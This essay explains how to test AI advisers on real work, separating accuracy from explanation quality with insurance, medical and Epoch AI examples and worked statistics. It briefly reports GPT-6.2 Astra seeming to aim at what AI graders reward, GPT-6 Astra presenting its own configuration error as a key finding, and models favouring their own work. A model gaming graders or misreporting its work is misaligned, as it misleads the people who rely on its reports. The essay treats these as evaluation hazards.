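A trial on the actual job can measure both how often an adviser is right and how much its explanations help people recognize when it is right. Many trials combine the two into a single score. Evaluators have to plan ahead to separate them, because a grader who has just read a persuasive explanation may score the decision too generously, and one who knows the decision was right may accept weak reasons too easily.

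Suppose an insurer wants an AI model to recommend one of four actions on each claim: pay in full, pay in part, refuse, or ask for more evidence. It could test the model like this:

1. Take a random sample of recent claims of every type the model will handle.
2. Write down which action counts as right for each claim before running the model.
3. Run the model as staff would use it, and store the recommended action separately from the reasons.
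4. Have one group of graders mark the actions without seeing the reasons.
5. Have another group rate the reasons without seeing those marks or the list of right actions.
6. Run altered versions of some claims and see whether the action changes when it should.
7. Put the two sets of marks together and report the results for each type of claim.

The sample should be random because people who pick cases from memory tend to pick striking ones. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* recommends starting from tasks that people do regularly. Many short cases are better than a few long ones because solving one clinical problem is a poor predictor of solving another (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008, *Script Concordance Tests*). The claims should be private or recent, so that the model can't have seen their outcomes in training.

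Storing the action separately means that someone has to interpret vague advice before they know the correct answer. They have to record "Consider paying, subject to review" as one of the four actions or as no answer. The test should use the same instructions the model gets in real use, because asking for reasons can change what a model decides.

The graders in step 5 can't be completely blind to whether the action was right, since someone who knows insurance will often work it out. They should have the same knowledge as the staff who will rely on the model and the same few minutes per claim, because the test is meant to measure how useful the explanations are to those staff. An expert can also check the reasons against the file, but that is a separate score.

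The evaluator can alter claims to test whether the model responds to the right details. One change is to move the date of an accident so that the policy no longer covers it. Another is to add an irrelevant passage like the ones that misled models in the economics exam. The evaluator can also add pressure from the user. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a model reads a case, ranks five possible diagnoses and gives its confidence in each. A simulated patient then insists on one belief for three turns, more forcefully each time, and the model gives a new ranking after each turn. The researchers run each conversation five times and compare the new rankings with the first to see whether the patient talked the model out of a correct diagnosis.

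### Three sources of a standard

The hardest step is often deciding what counts as a correct decision. The evaluator can judge a decision by what happened later, what a panel of experts would do, or whether the person responsible for the work would accept it.

| Standard | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Whether the patient turned out to have the disease | Slow, affected by luck, and often missing for the option nobody took |
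| Agreement with an expert panel | Whether specialists would choose the same treatment | The experts may share a mistake |
| Acceptance | Whether a maintainer would add the code to a project, or an employer would use the report | People may accept faulty work that looks good |

Outcomes are the best standard when they arrive soon and there are enough cases for luck to cancel out. Panels are useful when outcomes take years, as in cancer treatment. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compared models' answers with those of the 2025 St. Gallen panel, a group of breast cancer specialists. The models' first choice matched the panel's 54 to 64 per cent of the time. Agreement was 77.8 per cent on questions about follow-up care and 49.2 per cent on hormone receptor-positive cancer. *St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation*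 found agreement of 60 to 64 per cent for three older models and concluded that this was far from what clinics need.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the specialists agree with one another. If 60 per cent of a panel vote for the winning answer, the average member matches it only 60 per cent of the time. An evaluator should therefore compare each specialist with the rest of the panel and report that rate of agreement beside the model's.

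A shared mistake is more serious, because the whole panel can agree and be wrong. For example, a panel that relied on the textbooks of the time would have marked the neonatal nurses down. Adding experts with the same training doesn't help. The evaluator can include some cases with known outcomes and score the panel on them too. If the panel does badly, a model's agreement with it is little reason to trust the model's decisions.

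Whether a client would accept the work is the measure closest to what a business wants to know. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare AI work on real freelance projects with work by a paid professional. The score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good, by a standard that a paying client would accept. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8 per cent. But acceptance, like the ratings in preference training, depends on what people notice in the time they have, and a client can accept a building plan and discover a fault years later.

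### Script concordance tests

Medical schools use the script concordance test to score judgement without asking for an explanation. Each question describes an uncertain case, suggests a diagnosis or action, and then adds a new fact. The examinee rates how far the fact counts for or against the suggestion, on a scale from −2 to +2. In one example from Fournier and colleagues, a doctor is considering a scan for an elderly patient who may have a blood clot in the lung. The new fact is that the patient's kidneys have been working slightly less well than normal, which matters because the dye used in the scan could damage them.

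Between 10 and 20 experienced doctors take the same test separately, and their answers become the scoring key. The most popular answer earns 1 point, and any other answer earns the number of doctors who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular one. If 15 doctors choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0, those answers earn 1, 0.13 and 0.07 points. Fournier and colleagues say that an hour-long test of about 20 cases, with three questions each, gives reasonably reliable scores. Questions that divide the panel somewhat detect experience better than questions on which everyone agrees.

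PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises a 2025 study by McCoy and colleagues that gave ten models 750 of these questions. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8 per cent, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or fully qualified doctors. Their scores were markedly lower than the ones they usually get on multiple-choice medical exams. All ten models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

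The models chose extreme answers too often and failed to recognise when a new fact should change nothing. PcMed Project suggests that training a model to explain its thinking step by step may make it less flexible about uncertain cases. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier preprint of the research, reports in its abstract that o1-preview, which was trained to reason, did worse than GPT-4o. But o3 was also trained to reason and came first, so reasoning training can't be the whole explanation.

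Some of the low scores may also come from how models use the scale. In the example above, an examinee who answers −1 understands that the fact counts against the suggestion but earns only 0.13 points. An evaluator could score direction and strength separately, because a model that gets the direction right but exaggerates the strength needs different treatment from one that mistakes evidence against a suggestion for evidence in its favor.

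The scoring also gives credit for a wrong answer if a minority of the panel chose it, and none for a right answer if nobody on the panel did. Fournier and colleagues acknowledge that the best method is still debated. Replacing the doctors with AI models could make shared mistakes harder to find. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes a test that ChatGPT-4o wrote, with six models in place of the expert panel. Models often learn from much of the same text, so six of them may provide far fewer than six independent opinions.

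### ShadowBox and situational judgement tests

Gary Klein's ShadowBox method, which grew out of an idea by the New York firefighter Neil Hintze, collects decisions and reasons from the same person. The trainee reads a story that stops at several decision points. At each one, the trainee ranks a few options, such as possible next actions or cues to watch, and writes down why. The trainee then compares the ranking and the reasons with those of a small group of experts who have already done the exercise. The method is meant for training, but an evaluator could use it as a test by scoring the rankings and the reasons separately.

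One way to score the rankings is Spearman's rank correlation:

score = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of options. If the experts rank four options A, B, C, D and a trainee ranks them B, A, C, D, two options are each one place out, so the score is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. A second trainee who swaps C and D instead also scores 0.8, but only the second trainee would take the same action as the experts. The evaluator should therefore also report how often a trainee's top choice matches the experts'.

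Employers have long used situational judgement tests to select staff. Each question describes a problem at work, such as a customer shouting at a junior colleague, and asks which of several responses is best or worst. Experts usually decide which answers are correct. In *Situational Judgment Tests, Response Instructions, and Validity*, McDaniel, Hartman and colleagues (2007) pooled many studies and estimated a correlation of .26 between scores and job performance. That is useful for hiring but leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained.

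A high score on a situational judgement test may come from knowing what sounds professional. Krumm, Lievens and colleagues (2015) tested this in *How "Situational" Is Judgment in Situational Judgment Tests?* by removing the situation descriptions and leaving only the response options. This made no significant difference to how people did on 43 to 71 per cent of the items, so they could often pick the best response without knowing the problem.

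This objection is serious when the examinee is a language model, because its training data includes a vast amount of advice about good conduct at work. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) found that several chatbots beat a group of 276 people on such a test. The result shows that the models could identify the responses experts favour, but not that they would respond that way while dealing with an angry customer and a queue of other work. An evaluator can drop any item that the model answers correctly without the description of the situation, then simulate the remaining situations and score what the model does.

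### Grading the explanations

Explanations need a scoring guide that produces a range of marks. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), OpenAI's o1 received a perfect score for its written reasoning in 78 of 80 assessments. It put the correct diagnosis first 52 per cent of the time on a different set of cases, so these figures don't show how its reasoning scored when the diagnosis was wrong. But if both rates held on one set of cases, at least 94 per cent of the wrong diagnoses would come with perfect reasoning scores. A perfect score would then multiply the odds that a diagnosis was right by less than 1.1.

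Using a language model as the grader saves time but can reintroduce the bias toward fluent explanation. In *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students*, ChatGPT-4 gave students a median of 5 out of 6 for clinical reasoning, while physicians gave them 4. Agreement between them was 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although this figure can also be low when most students get similar marks. *Beyond Red Pen* found a much better correlation, 0.68, between ChatGPT's and human graders' marks for clinical reasoning, and suggests that ChatGPT tends to reward structured writing that follows the scoring guide.

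Training the grader on experts' marks can improve its agreement with experts. *ClinConsensus* (2026) trained a small model on physicians' decisions about whether answers met each item in a scoring guide. The model's agreement with one group of experts rose from 0.78 to 0.84, and with a separate group from 0.77 to 0.81, where 1 is again perfect. Checking against two groups is useful because a grader might learn the habits of just one.

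A newer model may also learn what graders like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at aiming for what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it is a reason to have people grade at least a sample of the responses.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

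Epoch AI used an employer's standard to test whether models could do its staff's jobs. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. It got one attempt per task and no human help.

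*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which researchers marked AI models' work against lists of what they would require from an employee. A score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch could hand the task over. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 per cent. Epoch had already removed one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

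The November round included newer versions of both. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. Hong found that, in research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a good reason not to let a model grade itself.

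A model that meets an average of 82 per cent of requirements can still fail every task by missing at least one requirement in each. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82 per cent chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about 14 per cent of the time. Hong and colleagues add that models may be meeting the easier requirements. An employer who has to find and fix the remaining faults may save less time than the score suggests.

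Epoch's scores combine decisions with presentation because both matter to an employer. Two failures from October show why an evaluator might want to separate them. In a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' answers, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about the models. That was an error of judgement that clear writing could easily hide. Fable 5.1's cluttered chart, by contrast, was a failure to communicate. Epoch could label each requirement as a test of either decisions or presentation and publish two scores without extra grading.

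### A worked example with 200 cases

In a hypothetical test on 200 claims, the insurer's model recommends the right action on 120, and staff rate 130 of its explanations as good.

| | Right action | Wrong action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 87 | 43 | 130 |
| Poor explanation | 33 | 37 | 70 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

From the first row, the likelihood ratio of a good explanation is:

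(87 ÷ 120) ÷ (43 ÷ 80) = 0.725 ÷ 0.5375 = 1.35

Another 200 claims would give a slightly different figure. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty uses the natural logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is:

√(1/87 − 1/120 + 1/43 − 1/80) = 0.118

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting back from logarithms, gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.07 to 1.70 for a good explanation's ratio. A good explanation therefore raises the chance that the action is right from 60 to 67 per cent. If the model's overall accuracy stays at 60 per cent, the interval for that raised chance is 62 to 72 per cent. The ratio for a poor explanation is 0.59, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.86, which lowers the chance to 47 per cent. The insurer might decide to send claims with poor explanations to a person.

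Splitting the results by type of claim changes that conclusion.

| | Routine claims | Disputed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Right actions with a good explanation | 72 of 90 (80%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Wrong actions with a good explanation | 8 of 10 (80%) | 35 of 70 (50%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 95% interval | 0.72 to 1.39 | 0.65 to 1.53 |

Within each type of claim, good explanations were equally common with right and wrong actions. The overall ratio was above 1 only because the model was more accurate and explained itself better on routine claims. Staff already know which claims are in dispute, so on these figures the explanation doesn't further help them judge whether an action is right. They should send disputed claims to a person, however good the model's explanations are. But the intervals are wide, and a larger test might show that explanations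 help a little.

HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which models failed more than 80 per cent of the time when they had to list the possible diagnoses, but less than 40 per cent of the time on the final diagnosis. One of the researchers told TechTarget that an average score can hide the fact that a model does very badly in one area and very well in others. The average would mislead a doctor who wanted help at the start of a case.

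### How many cases the test needs

In the forecasting tournament, the best composite of features in an explanation correlated with the accuracy of a single forecast at .19. The 200 invented claims happen to show the same correlation between good explanations and right actions. To plan a test that can detect a correlation of size r, an evaluator can use this approximation:

number of cases = (2.80 ÷ z)² + 3, where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

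The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5 per cent threshold of statistical significance, and 0.84, for 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation that exists. When r is .19, z is 0.1923, so the test needs (2.80 ÷ 0.1923)² + 3, or about 215, cases. A test with fewer cases is more likely to miss a correlation of this size.

| Number of cases | Chance of detecting a correlation of .19 |
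|---|---|
| 11 | 8% |
| 50 | 26% |
| 100 | 47% |
| 215 | 80% |

An insurer that wants separate answers for routine and disputed claims needs about 215 of each. Five runs of the same claim don't count as five cases, and neither do five versions with a detail changed, because they have too much in common.

A small trial is still worth running to measure accuracy. With 50 cases and a model that is right 60 per cent of the time, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. That is enough to rule out a very bad adviser, but 50 cases are too few to show whether the explanations are worth reading. Comparing forecasters rather than individual forecasts is easier in one respect, since detecting a correlation of .51 takes only about 28 people. But the tournament's figure came from people who had each explained at least ten forecasts, so the evaluator would still have to collect about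 280 explanations.

### Repeating the test when the model changes

A likelihood ratio applies to one version of a model, used in one way on one kind of case. Retraining can change how often the model is right and how often it gives good explanations for wrong actions, and one can change without the other. Suppose a new version of the insurer's model is right on 70 per cent of claims, and gives good explanations for 95 per cent of its right actions and 90 per cent of its wrong ones. It is right more often than the old version, but the ratio has fallen from 1.35 to 1.06. Staff who kept using the old ratio would think that a well-explained action had a 76 per cent chance of being right, when the true figure is 71 per cent.

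Something similar happened in Wen and colleagues' experiments with preference training. Accuracy can also change quickly. Claude Fable's average rose by 17 points between Epoch AI's October and November rounds, while GPT Astra's stayed the same. Even if the rounds are not perfectly comparable, an employer who saw the two tied in October and picked one would have wanted to compare them again in November.

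For a new version of the model, measuring the ratio again and discarding the old figure is more practical than proving that the ratio has not changed. To detect a fall in the correlation from .19 to zero with 80 per cent power, an evaluator would need about 430 cases for each version, assuming each version gets its own cases. The insurer can prepare by setting aside some closed claims every month, with the right action already recorded. It should keep these claims from the developer, because a model trained on them could score well on the test without handling new claims any better. It should also withhold the scoring guide for explanations, which a developer could use as a training target. Changes to the model's instructions, the documents it can search or the staff who read its advice can also alter the ratio, even without retraining.
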